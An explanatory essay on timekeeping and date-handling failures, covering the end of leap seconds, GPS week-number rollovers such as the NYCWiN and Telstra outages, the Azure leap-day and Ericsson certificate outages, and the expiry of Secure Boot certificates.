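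On 15 October 2026 the conference settled that question and brought the date forward. From 20 May 2027 the limit will be one hour (3,600 seconds). Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026) reports that the adopted resolution repeats the 30% estimate and the warning about unprepared infrastructure. Patrizia Tavella, who directs BIPM's time department, told *WIRED* that the conference chose 2027 because a negative leap second might be needed. Slovenske novice's *Prestopna sekunda se poslavlja* reports that the conference also ruled out any adjustment before the change takes effect. The 30% estimate therefore applies to the old rules, and unless governments reverse the decision, the chance of a negative leap second is now close to zero.

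Delegates from 69 countries took part in the vote on scrapping leap seconds, and International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* describes the result as a majority vote. Britain, which has a historical attachment to Greenwich Mean Time, had opposed the proposal, as had Russia, which was concerned about its Glonass navigation satellites. Glonass follows UTC, including its leap seconds, whereas GPS keeps its own continuous time. BIPM feared that if it delayed, organisations would switch from UTC to a satellite system's time and the world would lose its common standard.

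Some astronomers and others object on principle that civil time should follow the Earth's rotation, which has always defined the day. The practical loss is small, because time zones already put clocks more than an hour off solar time in many countries, and daylight-saving time moves them by an hour twice a year. The gap that the new rule allows will also grow slowly. Published estimates of when the first "leap hour" might be due range from more than 1,000 years to around 3,000.

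A leap hour would be a far larger step than any leap second, and software would be carrying it out for the first time. The new rule leaves this problem to later generations, as the two-digit year did, but they have many centuries to prepare and could shift their time zones instead. The risk of a leap hour is therefore a weak reason to keep leap seconds, which have caused failures within the last 15 years.

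Seaman's objection is more serious, because it concerns software in use now. Astronomers' programs often treat UTC as a good approximation to the Earth's rotation, which it was as long as the gap between them stayed below 0.9 seconds. Ending leap seconds removes the trigger for some latent faults, but it also lets this gap slowly grow past the old limit. The sky turns through 15 arcseconds in one second, a large angle for a telescope, so a program that relies on the limit can then point the telescope at the wrong place or calculate a wrong position without reporting an error.

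Seaman found that 1,312 of the roughly 11,600 files in IRAF contained a word connected with time. The year 2000 inventory of the same package had listed about 124. He expected roughly ten times as many files to need changes, and the work to take one person three to five years, compared with one and a half to two for the year 2000. The factor of ten is probably too high, since 857 of the files matched the word "second", which programmers also use for the item after the first. His comparison of the work is more convincing, because expanding a two-digit year is mechanical, but here someone has to read each calculation and decide whether it needs atomic time or the Earth's rotation angle.

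These repairs fall mainly to a small group of specialists who know about the problem. They can get the difference between UT1 and UTC from the IERS and from navigation satellites, although each program still needs a way to receive it. They will have about four years before the gap passes 0.9 seconds if it starts near zero and grows by 0.22 seconds a year. Programs that handle old observations will always need the list of 27 leap seconds.

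The decision does not fix programs that assume time never goes backwards. An administrator can still set a fast clock back by hand, and a faulty time server can do the same to every machine that relies on it. Either change would trigger the fault that Cloudflare found in 2017 in any program that still has it, but only on machines whose clocks were set back.

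## GPS week-number rollovers in 1999 and 2019

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, keeps its own time without leap seconds, but the way its satellites broadcast the date causes a different fault. Each satellite sends a week number and the number of seconds elapsed in that week. The original civilian signal uses ten binary digits for the week number, so it can count only from 0 to 1,023. The count began on 6 January 1980 and returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It did so on the night of 21 August 1999 and again on 6 April 2019. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* gives 20 November 2038 as the next date, ten months after the clocks of many 32-bit computers overflow.

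### Correct positions and wrong dates

After a rollover, a receiver can report the correct position but a date that is wrong by almost 20 years. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites took to arrive, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves that position by about a foot. But an error of exactly 1,024 weeks changes neither the day of the week nor the time of day, so the position can still be correct.

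The week number matters when a GPS receiver converts GPS time into a date in UTC. A driver may never look at that date, but many organisations buy GPS receivers only as clocks. Electricity companies use them to compare measurements from distant substations, and phone networks use them to synchronise their masts. Computers on those networks also need the right date to check security certificates, which are valid only between two dates. For this reason, the US Department of Homeland Security's April 2018 memorandum, *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event*, concerns owners of equipment that obtains UTC from GPS.

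### How a receiver works out the year

A broadcast week number fits several dates, spaced 7,168 days apart. Receivers usually choose between them by windowing, applied to weeks instead of years. They pick the one date that falls within the 1,024 weeks after a base date in their firmware, the software built into the device.

Suppose a receiver's base date is 1 January 2003. In mid-August 2022, the satellites broadcast week 175, the same week number they had broadcast around that date.

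| True date | Other date that fits the signal | Receiver reports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2022 | 31 December 2002, before the base date | 16 August 2022 |
| 17 August 2022 | 1 January 2003, the base date itself | 1 January 2003 |

This receiver would have kept working through the official rollover in April 2019 and failed more than three years later. A receiver that compares whole weeks would fail slightly earlier, on Sunday 14 August, because GPS weeks start on Sundays. Many of the known failure dates fall on a weekend for the same reason.

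The firmware's date is a common choice of base date, according to Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2019). With this choice, a new product gives correct dates for almost 20 years, whenever the maker releases it. Each product, and sometimes each version of a product, therefore has its own failure date.

### The rollovers of 1999 and 2019

The August 1999 rollover came four months before the year 2000. The US Coast Guard had warned that some receivers would not handle it correctly, but relatively few organisations depended on GPS and the disruption was minor.

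By 2019 far more systems relied on GPS, and the warnings were more extensive. A year before the rollover, the Department of Homeland Security told owners that some devices had failed tests. It advised them to find out whether they relied on GPS for UTC, ask manufacturers about their equipment and update the firmware. Other agencies followed. The last was the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which sent its notice to aircraft operators on 3 April, three days before the rollover.

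Some of the advice about the 2019 rollover was too reassuring. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told ship operators in *Safety Bulletin 13* (2019) that equipment installed after August 1999 carried minimal risk. New York City's wireless network, installed between 2007 and 2009, failed on the night of the rollover.

The 2019 rollover also disrupted flights and weather balloon launches. Honeywell's *Service Information Letter Briefing* (2019) shows that the company had tested its aircraft receivers and written to operators about the results. Even so, airlines in China cancelled some flights and KLM delayed one, reportedly because technicians had not installed the update. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019) reports that the rollover affected Australian weather balloons. Some weather stations stopped launching balloons for up to two weeks because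 of older ground equipment made by the Finnish company Vaisala.

### New York City's wireless network

The New York City Wireless Network (NYCWiN) carried voice, video and data for the emergency services and other city agencies. In 2008 the official in charge told the city council that it would have 400 sites, two fully redundant control centres, backup generators and several fibre routes. He said it was "designed for greater reliability, resiliency and redundancy" than commercial networks. These measures did not help when the GPS receivers at the sites all had the same fault.

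The city hired Gartner, the research firm that had forecast year 2000 failures, to find out what had happened. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) reports that the receivers lost their lock on the satellites at the rollover, just before 8 p.m. on Saturday 6 April. The sites kept working for a while on stored time and position data. As those data expired, the sites fell out of sync, and a mobile network of this kind can pass connections only between synchronised sites. The sites went down one by one during the night.

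The city did not restore full service until 17 April. Its Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications recorded an outage of about 11 days (15,840 minutes). Associated Press (2019) reported that the fault disabled 40 police licence-plate readers and affected wireless water meters and traffic lights at 13,000 intersections. The lights probably lost only their connection to the control centre, since the mayor said there had been no serious impact.

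In Government Technology's *Audit of NYC Wireless Network Crash Outlines Causes, Fixes*, the mayor's deputy press secretary says the outage had no effect on the city's functioning. But DoITT counted it as a critical public safety outage, and Gartner found that it had affected about ten agencies. The public may have noticed little, because the police and fire departments had begun moving critical systems to commercial networks, which kept working.

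Gartner concluded that a firmware update for the receivers would have prevented the outage. The update had been available beforehand, but installing it required a visit to every site. Northrop Grumman, the contractor that ran the network, did not raise this with the city. If the network still had 400 sites and the repair meant visiting them all, crews had to visit about 36 a day to finish in 11 days.

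Gartner also blamed the network's age. The network cost more than $40 million a year to run, and the city had been discussing for about five years how to close it. In January 2016 DoITT had asked the agencies to leave by June 2019, two months after the rollover. Few people want to pay for 400 site visits to a network that is about to close. As with systems that used two-digit years, the network was still running when the date arrived.

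The city and its contractor had no regular, structured discussions about preparing for failures. *A bug crashed city's wireless network. Report says it was avoidable*, a press account of Gartner's findings reprinted by Pulse Uganda, reports that officials in the police and emergency management departments knew about the rollover, while DoITT said it did not. The federal warning had therefore reached New York, but not the department that needed it. Gartner relied on 51 interviews and did not forensically examine the equipment, so its account of the preparations is more reliable than its account of the technical fault.

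### Failures on other dates

Notices about affected equipment show that the failures were spread over several years, depending on the base date in each device's firmware. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Panasonic's *GPS Week Rollover issue* (2019) both warned of a rollover seven months after the official one. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Software update needed for GPS receivers* gave shipowners a 2022 deadline for JRC equipment. MOBATIME's *GPS Week Number Rollover 2025* covers clocks that keep other equipment synchronised, and Koden Electronics lists its marine receivers and displays.

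| Equipment | Date given |
|---|---|
| Some Koden navigation displays | 15 August 2010 |
| Cisco routers and Panasonic laptops with certain modems | 3 November 2019 |
| Panasonic laptops with other modems | 21 February 2021 |
| Some JRC marine receivers | Update needed before 15 May 2022 |
| MOBATIME clock receivers | 13 September, 21 December and 25 December 2025 |
| Some Koden marine receivers | 27 September 2036 |

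Products that share a component tend to fail on the same date. The Cisco routers and Panasonic laptops used modems from closely related product lines. Apple, too, warned owners of older iPhones and iPads about 3 November 2019. Differences in base dates therefore split one large simultaneous failure into smaller ones that affect multiple brands.

Even an owner who knows a receiver's exact model may not be able to work out its rollover date. Synergy Systems' *Motorola Oncore 1024 Week Roll* (2019) describes a receiver whose maker gave the default date as 1 January 2000, while a sample unit showed a software date of 23 August 2000. If these are base dates, the receiver fails on 17 August 2019 or on 8 April 2020. Synergy Systems advises owners to query the receiver with a command. One Koden product has three possible rollover dates, and its serial numbers do not show which applies.

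Two well-known failures that resemble GPS rollovers had more complicated causes.

On 24 October 2021, older versions of gpsd, a free program that passes the time from a GPS receiver to other software, could set a computer's date back to March 2002. Sensor Tips explains that an error in the program's code made it subtract 1,024 from the week number, even though the satellites' counter did not overflow that day. The error was in a check that used leap seconds to detect impossible dates. GPS time is ahead of UTC by the number of leap seconds added since 1980, which has been 18 since the end of 2016. The developers expected another leap second before week 2,180, so the check rejected any later week if the gap was still below 19 seconds. No leap second was added, and the check rejected the correct date. The developers released a corrected version on 21 September 2021, which gave users 33 days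 to install it.

In January 2022 the clocks in many older Hondas went back to 2002. American Honda's *Clock Repair Procedure* (2022) attributes this to a rollover in the GPS receiver at midnight local time on 1 January. That explanation is incomplete, because GPS weeks change at the same instant everywhere, and going back 1,024 weeks from 1 January 2022 gives 18 May 2002, not the 1 January 2002 that the clocks showed. Sophos' *Honda cars in flashback to 2002* relays an owner's report that the GPS unit in his car gave a date in May 2002 while the clock stayed at 1 January. The receiver probably went back 1,024 weeks and the clock software then fell back on a default date, as some PCs had done in 2000, but Honda has not confirmed this. Honda had implied that the clocks would correct themselves in August 2022. Not all of them did, since American Honda's *Clock Repair Procedure for Vehicle Navigation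 Systems Using the White Map Disc* (2023) still gave dealers a repair for older Acura models the following April.

### The Telstra outage of July 2026

The most damaging rollover failure on record happened on 8 July 2026, more than seven years after the official 2019 rollover. Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, lost much of its mobile network because a GPS card in Melbourne gave a date in November 2006.

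The card was a standby time source in a server that distributed the time to other equipment. The server normally took its time from a more authoritative server elsewhere. The supplier had warned that the card needed new firmware. Telstra's chief executive told a Senate inquiry that engineers had considered the update and decided that it affected a feature they did not use, as iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix* reports.

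That was a reasonable judgement until October 2025, when the Melbourne server kept losing its connection to its usual source and engineers switched it to the GPS card. They did not record the change, so nobody reconsidered the update, even after a reminder in January 2026. The card apparently gave the right date for the next nine months. Then technicians replaced the server's chassis to fix a power supply. When they switched the server back on at 2:50 a.m., the card restarted and calculated a date 1,024 weeks too early. The card had been unsafe since an earlier date but failed only when it restarted, so Telstra could not have predicted the night of the failure from a list of rollover dates.

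A latent fault in one card could cascade through the network because of changes Telstra had made in 2020. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review for the company, explains that the servers had begun to take the time from one another. Equipment on the network accepted a date if most of its sources agreed on it, which protects against a wrong date only if the sources are independent. The wrong date passed from server to server until most sources agreed on it, but they had all got it from the same card.

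Security certificates issued in the 2020s are not valid in 2006, so phones could no longer register. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that the outage affected about 45% of calls and data sessions at its peak. CNA's *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony* reports that it also disrupted card payments and halted trains. Engineers did not isolate the server until 7:11 a.m., more than four hours after the restart. By then, the two specialists who had worked on it were on mandatory rest, and staff on duty could find no record of the night's work.

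During the outage, 604 calls to the emergency number failed, a figure Telstra later raised to 611. Of the 604 callers, 172 got through on the networks of its competitors Optus and TPG. No one reported serious harm from the failed calls.

### Scattered failures compared with synchronized ones

Those 172 callers are good evidence that it helps when failures are scattered over time. Their phones could switch to another network because the other networks had not failed that same morning. If every carrier's timing equipment had gone back to 2006 at once, the phones would have had no network to switch to. Scattered failures also shorten the queue for engineers and spare parts.

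The disadvantage of scattered rollover dates is that they get much less attention. Governments warned about the 6 April 2019 rollover for a year, but a rollover that affects one model of receiver may be mentioned only in its maker's service bulletins. Fewer owners will install the update, and those whose receivers fail will take longer to suspect the cause.

These effects can offset each other. Suppose again that 50 engineers each need two days per repair, and that 10,000 receivers have the fault.

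| | One publicised date | 20 obscure dates |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who update in time | 95% | 60% |
| Failures on each date | 500 | 200 |
| Average wait for repair | 11 days | 5 days |
| Total failures | 500 | 4,000 |
| Total downtime | 5,500 system-days | 20,000 system-days |

Scattering more than halves the average wait, but it leads to eight times as many failures and nearly four times as much downtime. With these numbers, it reduces total downtime only if about 81% or more of owners update without the publicity. The percentages are invented, and real ones would vary widely between airlines and car owners.

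Losing three phone networks on the same day is more dangerous than losing one on each of three days, even though the total downtime is the same. Spreading failures over several dates is therefore probably worth some extra failures when services can replace one another. A single well-publicised date would be better for car clocks and laptops, which do not back each other up.

New York's network failed on the official rollover date despite a year of warnings, and it took far longer to recover than Telstra's.

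Manufacturers can keep much of the benefit of scattered rollover dates and reduce the drawbacks by publishing the date for each product, as Koden and MOBATIME do. They can also test other dates as well as the official one, as the timing company Microsemi recommends in its *GPS Week Rollover Application Note*. Owners still have to check the published dates against their equipment, and do so again whenever they change how they use a device.

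### The 13-bit week number

Newer GPS satellites also broadcast civilian signals with a 13-digit binary week number, which counts 8,192 weeks, or about 157 years, and will not return to zero until 2137. The satellites still send the old signal because millions of existing receivers depend on it and can read only its ten-digit week number. GPS operators therefore cannot end the problem by changing a rule, as timekeepers did with leap seconds. Each receiver has to use the new signals, and a software update is not enough if its hardware picks up only the original frequency.

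No one knows how many receivers use the longer count. Many apparently do not, since the manufacturers' notices give rollover dates in the 2020s and 2030s for equipment sold long after 1999. Receivers that use Europe's Galileo or China's BeiDou as well as GPS can also check the date against the longer week numbers those systems broadcast.

A receiver using the old signal can also avoid the problem by moving its base date forward as time passes. One Koden model does this automatically. The method depends on the receiver storing a recent date, so a receiver that loses its memory when the power goes off could still restart with a date in the wrong decade.

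## The Azure leap-day outage of 2012 and the Ericsson certificate expiry of 2018

Telstra's phones were cut off because a wrong date made valid security certificates look invalid. Certificates were also involved in two earlier failures, in which one supplier's software stopped services for many customers at once. On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, could not create the certificates that new virtual machines needed. On 6 December 2018, a certificate in phone-network equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson expired, and operators in several countries lost mobile data service at the same time.

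### What a certificate is and why it expires

A digital certificate is a small file that helps one computer check the identity of another. It relies on two mathematically linked keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key that only its holder can use to decrypt it. The certificate links the public key to a name, such as a website or a piece of equipment, and carries its issuer's digital signature. Daffron and Quantrill (2018) explain in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* that TLS, the most common system for securing web connections, uses certificates to confirm who is at the other end.

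A certificate also contains a start date and an expiry date, and a computer normally refuses to connect if its clock shows a time outside that period.

Expiry limits the harm from a stolen private key. The owner can cancel the certificate, but computers do not always check for cancellations, so a thief may be able to impersonate the owner until the certificate expires. If the theft happens at a random moment in the certificate's life, expiry is on average six months away for a one-year certificate and five years away for a ten-year one.

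Issuers set a certificate's expiry date on purpose, and expiry does no harm if the owner installs a new certificate in time. Owners can easily forget to do this when a certificate lasts for many years, like the Secure Boot certificates from 2011 that began to expire in 2026.

### How Azure produced a date that did not exist

Azure's customers run their programs on virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share physical servers in Microsoft's data centres. In 2012 Microsoft grouped these servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller so that certain faults would stay within one cluster. But the clusters that ran customers' programs all used the same supporting software.

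Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) traces the failure to a small program called the guest agent, which ran inside each virtual machine. When a new virtual machine started, its guest agent created a certificate so that the server could send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. The certificate was valid for a year, and the guest agent calculated its expiry date by adding one to the year:

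29 February 2012 → 29 February 2013

There is no such date, so the guest agent failed to create the certificate and shut down. The tape program from Prime Computer probably made the same mistake in 1992. The calculation works on 1,460 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle. Azure had opened commercially in February 2010, so this was its first leap day.

Running virtual machines already had their certificates, so they kept working. Without automatic recovery, the fault would mainly have stopped customers from starting new machines for a day.

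### How automatic recovery spread the fault

A second program on each server, the host agent, waited 25 minutes for a new virtual machine's guest agent to make contact. If no contact came, it reinstalled the virtual machine's operating system and tried again. After three failures it reported the server as broken, because Microsoft's engineers had assumed that a software fault would produce an error message.

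The cluster's controller then took the server out of service and moved all its virtual machines to other servers. This is the right response to broken hardware, but on leap day each move created a new virtual machine that needed a new certificate. A virtual machine that had been working would therefore fail on its new server, and 75 minutes later the host agent there would report that server as broken too.

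Suppose that each withdrawn server's virtual machines go to five other servers. The first withdrawal leads to five more after 75 minutes, then to 25, 125 and 625 at further 75-minute intervals. Five hours after the first withdrawal, 781 servers would be out of service, which is most of a cluster. The real spread would slow as healthy servers ran short.

Microsoft had set a limit to prevent this. If too many servers in a cluster appeared broken, the controller stopped moving virtual machines and installing updates until staff had investigated. Some clusters reached the limit at 01:15 UTC, 75 minutes after leap day began. Virtual machines moved at that point would have needed another 75 minutes to bring down their new servers, so the first failures in these clusters must have come from the shared trigger, before the cascade could add more.

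These clusters failed so quickly because Microsoft was updating their software at the time, which set off the fault immediately, while elsewhere it spread more slowly. The update was bad luck for the customers in those clusters, but the alarms it caused gave Microsoft an earlier warning about the other clusters.

### The worldwide suspension and the second outage

Developers found the error at 02:38. At 02:55 Microsoft suspended management functions in every cluster worldwide, which it had never done before. Customers could no longer start, stop, update or scale up their applications, but those already running could continue. Microsoft chose a small outage for everyone to avoid a larger one, because a customer who tried to replace a working virtual machine would have lost it. Most applications with several virtual machines stayed available, although some had less capacity.

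| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February, 00:00 | New virtual machines begin to fail |
| 01:15 | First clusters reach the limit |
| 02:38 | Developers identify the error |
| 02:55 | Microsoft suspends management functions worldwide |
| 07:20 | Corrected guest agent ready |
| 10:11 | Correction works in one production cluster and goes to the others |
| 10:47 | Faulty repair disconnects seven clusters |
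| 13:23 | Most clusters have management functions again |
| 13:40 | Microsoft begins repairing the seven clusters |
| 16:00 | The seven clusters are largely working |
| 1 March, 10:15 | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

For the main repair, engineers tried the corrected guest agent in a test cluster, on some of Microsoft's own applications and in one production cluster before deploying it everywhere.

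Seven clusters needed different treatment because they had just begun the update and had a mix of old and new software. Engineers decided to return them to the older host agent. They tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy, then sent it to every server in the seven clusters at once. A normal update would have taken many hours because it moves through a cluster in stages to keep customers' applications available.

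The package combined the older host agent with an incompatible networking component written for the newer one. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. The engineers had not checked the network connection in their test. Some of Azure's shared services also ran in these clusters, so applications elsewhere that depended on those services failed too.

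Bill Laing, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Azure, announced that most customers had their service back by 10:57, ten minutes after the second outage began. This may well have been true, but Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Windows Azure; Microsoft Blames Leap Year* (2012) reports that some customers in the southern United States still lacked full management functions at 01:25 the next day.

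For the seven clusters, waiting until midnight UTC would have been better than the risky repair. The trigger was due to disappear then, because adding a year to 1 March 2012 gives a real date. With automatic recovery and management functions switched off, the clusters' healthy virtual machines could have kept running until that time. The cautious repair was worth making that morning on the other clusters, most of which regained their management functions more than ten hours before midnight.

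Microsoft gave a 33% credit on that month's bill to every customer of the main services involved, whether or not the outage had affected them. It also promised better tests for date faults and said it would change the recovery software to distinguish a failed guest agent from broken hardware.

### The certificate that expired on 6 December 2018

The Ericsson product that failed in 2018, the SGSN–MME, tracks each phone's location and controls its connection to the network, so phones cannot use mobile data without it. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) attributes the failure to an expired certificate in two versions of the software.

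The certificate expired everywhere at 04:30 GMT, which was 1:30 p.m. in Japan, so no operator could warn another.

In Britain, the operator O2 lost its data services immediately, and some calls and text messages also failed. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. About seven million more people used companies that resell O2's service, according to TechRadar's *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage*. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a working fix, then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network.

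SoftBank, one of Japan's largest operators, lost its 4G network at 1:39 p.m. local time, nine minutes after the expiry. The outage lasted 4 hours and 25 minutes and affected about 30.6 million lines. Phones that could not use 4G switched to the older 3G network and congested it, so a small cascade followed the common-cause failure. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that QR code payments and some delivery services stopped working and customers crowded into SoftBank's shops.

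OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) used data from customers' phones on hundreds of networks and found a sudden loss of 4G at three operators. One of them was MobiFone in Vietnam, which took seven hours to return to normal.

Nobody has published a full list of the operators involved. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) says, citing Ericsson, that the software also failed at operators "across 11 countries". TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks* interprets this as 11 countries besides Japan, and says Ericsson would not give a number. OpenSignal found a large drop in only three countries, so the others probably had smaller disruptions, or too few phones supplying data for OpenSignal to detect them.

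### Why the switches kept failing

In slides for the Japanese government, SoftBank explains how an expired certificate stopped the whole switch, not just one connection. The certificate protected an encrypted link that the switch's health monitor checked. Once the certificate expired, the monitor could no longer check the link, and the software treated this as a serious fault and restarted the switch. Restarting didn't help because the certificate was still expired. As in the Azure outage, an automatic response designed for a different kind of fault caused much of the damage.

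SoftBank's switches were in two centres, in eastern and western Japan, that backed each other up, but every switch ran the same software. The failure also set off alarms in the surrounding equipment, which made its source hard to find. Engineers first suspected the transmission lines that both centres shared, and took 2 hours and 15 minutes to trace the fault to the switches.

They then went back to the previous version of the software, which contained no certificate. Western Japan had service again 73 minutes after they started, and the rest of the country within another half hour. SoftBank routinely kept several older versions on a backup server, which probably helped it recover in about a fifth of the time O2 needed.

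SoftBank had introduced the faulty version cautiously, running it alongside the old one from 14 March to 26 April 2018 and seeing no problem. A staggered rollout catches faults that appear soon after installation, but this fault could not appear until December, and by then the new version was on every switch.

SoftBank did not know that the software contained a certificate with an expiry date. It later told the ministry's accident review panel that the certificate belonged to a feature added at another party's request. According to the ministry, only one of Ericsson's subcontractors could see the certificate, while Ericsson and SoftBank could not. The programmers had written it into the software, so an operator could replace it only by installing a different version.

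### Should the operators have found it?

Ofcom investigated O2 and closed the case in November 2019 without finding a breach. It concluded that O2's tests were robust, that nobody had told O2 about the embedded certificate, and that finding the fault beforehand would not have been technically or commercially feasible.

The last conclusion seems too generous about what was technically possible. Four days after the outage, SoftBank made it a rule to test new software with the clock set to a future date. Chrysler had tested a whole factory this way in 1997. An expired certificate is also easier to find than a leap-day error, because it stays expired. A single test with the clock set to the equipment's planned retirement date should reveal all the certificates that will expire before then, provided the test runs the code that uses them. The same test would miss a fault that appears only on 29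 February.

Ofcom's decision to clear O2 is easier to defend, because it judged the company by industry practice at the time, and such tests were apparently uncommon. After the SoftBank outage, the Japanese ministry inspected the country's three mobile operators and found that they tested new software carefully and in stages, but urgently needed better ways to manage expiry dates hidden in that software. The operators that had kept working in December 2018 may simply have been lucky in their choice of equipment.

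### Separate companies with one supplier

Microsoft owned all the Azure clusters and could suspend them with one decision. Nobody could do this for the Ericsson switches, because O2 and SoftBank had different owners, engineers and regulators. Each had to diagnose its own network while Ericsson was helping others. In both cases, though, systems that looked separate were exposed to the same fault because they ran the same code.

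Giffgaff, Tesco Mobile and Sky Mobile competed with O2 for customers, but their service failed when O2's did because they used its network. In Japan the same thing happened to LINE Mobile, which used SoftBank's network for about 100,000 lines. A household that had phone contracts with both O2 and Tesco Mobile in case one failed would have lost mobile data on both.

Companies with their own networks can also share a supplier without their customers knowing. If operators choose their suppliers independently, the chance that two of them have the same one is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. With three suppliers holding 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, it is

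0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

More than a third of such pairs would share a supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, revealing that airlines, banks and hospitals shared it as a supplier.

A fault in a supplier's software does not always affect all its customers. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that Telstra, another Ericsson customer, had no trouble, presumably because it did not use either of the two faulty versions. Running different versions gave Ericsson's customers some accidental protection. TechRadar relays a suggestion that O2 failed because it was using the latest version. If so, O2 was worse off that day for having updated promptly, which companies have good security reasons to do.

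The dependence can also extend through several companies. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that the failure affected Transport for London's timetable service and some NHS trusts. A hospital manager might have known that the trust relied on O2, and could perhaps have learned that O2 relied on Ericsson, but could not have found out about a certificate that only a subcontractor could see.

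### What the defences cost

SoftBank bought switches from a second supplier and had them in place by 26 June 2019. It planned to leave them idle in normal times, because the two suppliers' products have different features and running them together could cause new faults. A member of the ministry's panel pointed out that management and operating costs might double or triple. SoftBank replied that a second system could keep most services running while engineers repaired the first.

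For a network with 30 million lines, this may well be worth the money. However, an idle backup hardly ever runs, so SoftBank has to test it regularly with realistic traffic. The panel also warned against recommending a second supplier in every case, because switching between the two could go wrong and cause further failures.

A second supplier gives better protection against certificate expiry than against leap-day errors. Two companies are unlikely to embed certificates that expire at the same moment, but they could easily make the same leap-day mistake, as many separate programmers have done.

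Monitoring expiry dates costs far less than a second set of switches. Ericsson had checked the certificates in SoftBank's most important equipment within five days and in everything else by 27 December. SoftBank planned to install software by the end of January 2019 that would let its own staff see and renew the certificate. Finding certificates that nobody has listed is the difficult part, and the Japanese ministry revised its recommended standards in July 2019 to deal with this. Under the revised standards, operators should forbid suppliers to embed certificates with expiry dates in critical software, and should be able to look up the dates at any time. They should also keep several older versions of such software, as SoftBank had done.

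A panel member suggested that a later expiry date would have prevented the outage with even less effort. The certificate did not need a short life because it had not come from an outside certificate authority. This remedy would work if the equipment was retired before the certificate expired. But the programmers who chose two-digit years also expected their systems to be out of use in time, and a long-lived certificate gives a thief longer to use a stolen key.

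Limits on automatic recovery would have helped in both cases, but the right limit is hard to choose. Suppose a power fault stops 40 servers in a cluster of 1,000. If the controller stops moving virtual machines once 30 servers have failed, some customers are left without service. A limit of 100 would allow the recovery, but it would also let a fault like the leap-day one take down 100 servers before automatic recovery stopped.

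A better rule would consider the cause of failures as well as their number. If a virtual machine fails on one server and then on another that was working normally, the fault is more likely in the virtual machine, and moving it again will only spread the failure to more servers. SoftBank and Ericsson began work on a similar distinction for the switches, which would restart only for faults that prevented them from providing service. For other faults, the switches would keep running and alert staff. The risk is that engineers misclassify a serious fault and a switch that needs a restart keeps running.

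## Secure Boot certificates in 2026 and 32-bit clocks in 2038

O2 and SoftBank could not see the expiry date that stopped their switches, but the deadlines for two larger repairs are public. In 2024 Microsoft began replacing Secure Boot certificates that were due to expire on Windows PCs in 2026, and programmers have worked for years to fix a 32-bit clock counter that overflows in January 2038. These repairs are a fair test of whether the habits formed during Y2K work in the late 1990s have lasted.

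### What the Secure Boot certificates do

Secure Boot is a check that a PC's firmware makes before Windows starts. The firmware compares the digital signature on each piece of start-up software with a list of certificates it trusts, and it also keeps a list of banned software. The check arrived with Windows 8 as a defence against bootkits, malicious programs that load before antivirus software and can hide from it. The ban list needs regular additions because attackers can exploit older start-up programs that Microsoft has signed but not yet banned. A bootkit called BlackLotus did this in 2023 to get past Secure Boot on fully updated PCs.

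All Windows devices have carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot began, according to Microsoft (2025), which lists the certificates' dates and purposes.

| Certificate issued in 2011 | Expiry date | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the trusted and banned lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' start-up software and the firmware on add-in cards |
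| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The program that starts Windows |

Microsoft announced the month of the first expiry a year ahead, but did not add the exact dates to this list until 18 May 2026, five weeks before the first certificate expired.

### Why PCs kept starting

The shared expiry date on every Windows PC did not have the same result as the Ericsson fault, which was similar but far smaller in scale, because the firmware does not check the date. Secure Boot checks only whether a signature is covered by the trusted list and absent from the banned one, according to the German IT consultancy five9s (2026). Software that Microsoft signed before the expiry still passes, but Microsoft can no longer use the old certificates to sign anything new.

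The harm from expiry is therefore gradual. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the replacements will start normally and install ordinary updates, but will not receive new versions of the program that starts Windows or additions to the banned list. If someone discovers another BlackLotus in 2027, Microsoft can protect the updated PCs, but the others will all have the same vulnerability, which an attacker could use to make them fail at once.

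Some problems may appear sooner. Microsoft also warns that a PC without the new certificates will not trust other companies' software signed with them, so a new Linux installer could fail to start on it. Fakti's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, published after the last certificate expired in October, still describes a loss of future protection and no sudden shutdowns.

### Delivering the new certificates

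The replacement certificates have to go into the firmware, which differs between PC models. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026), Nuno Costa of Microsoft calls the work one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows world, covering millions of device configurations.

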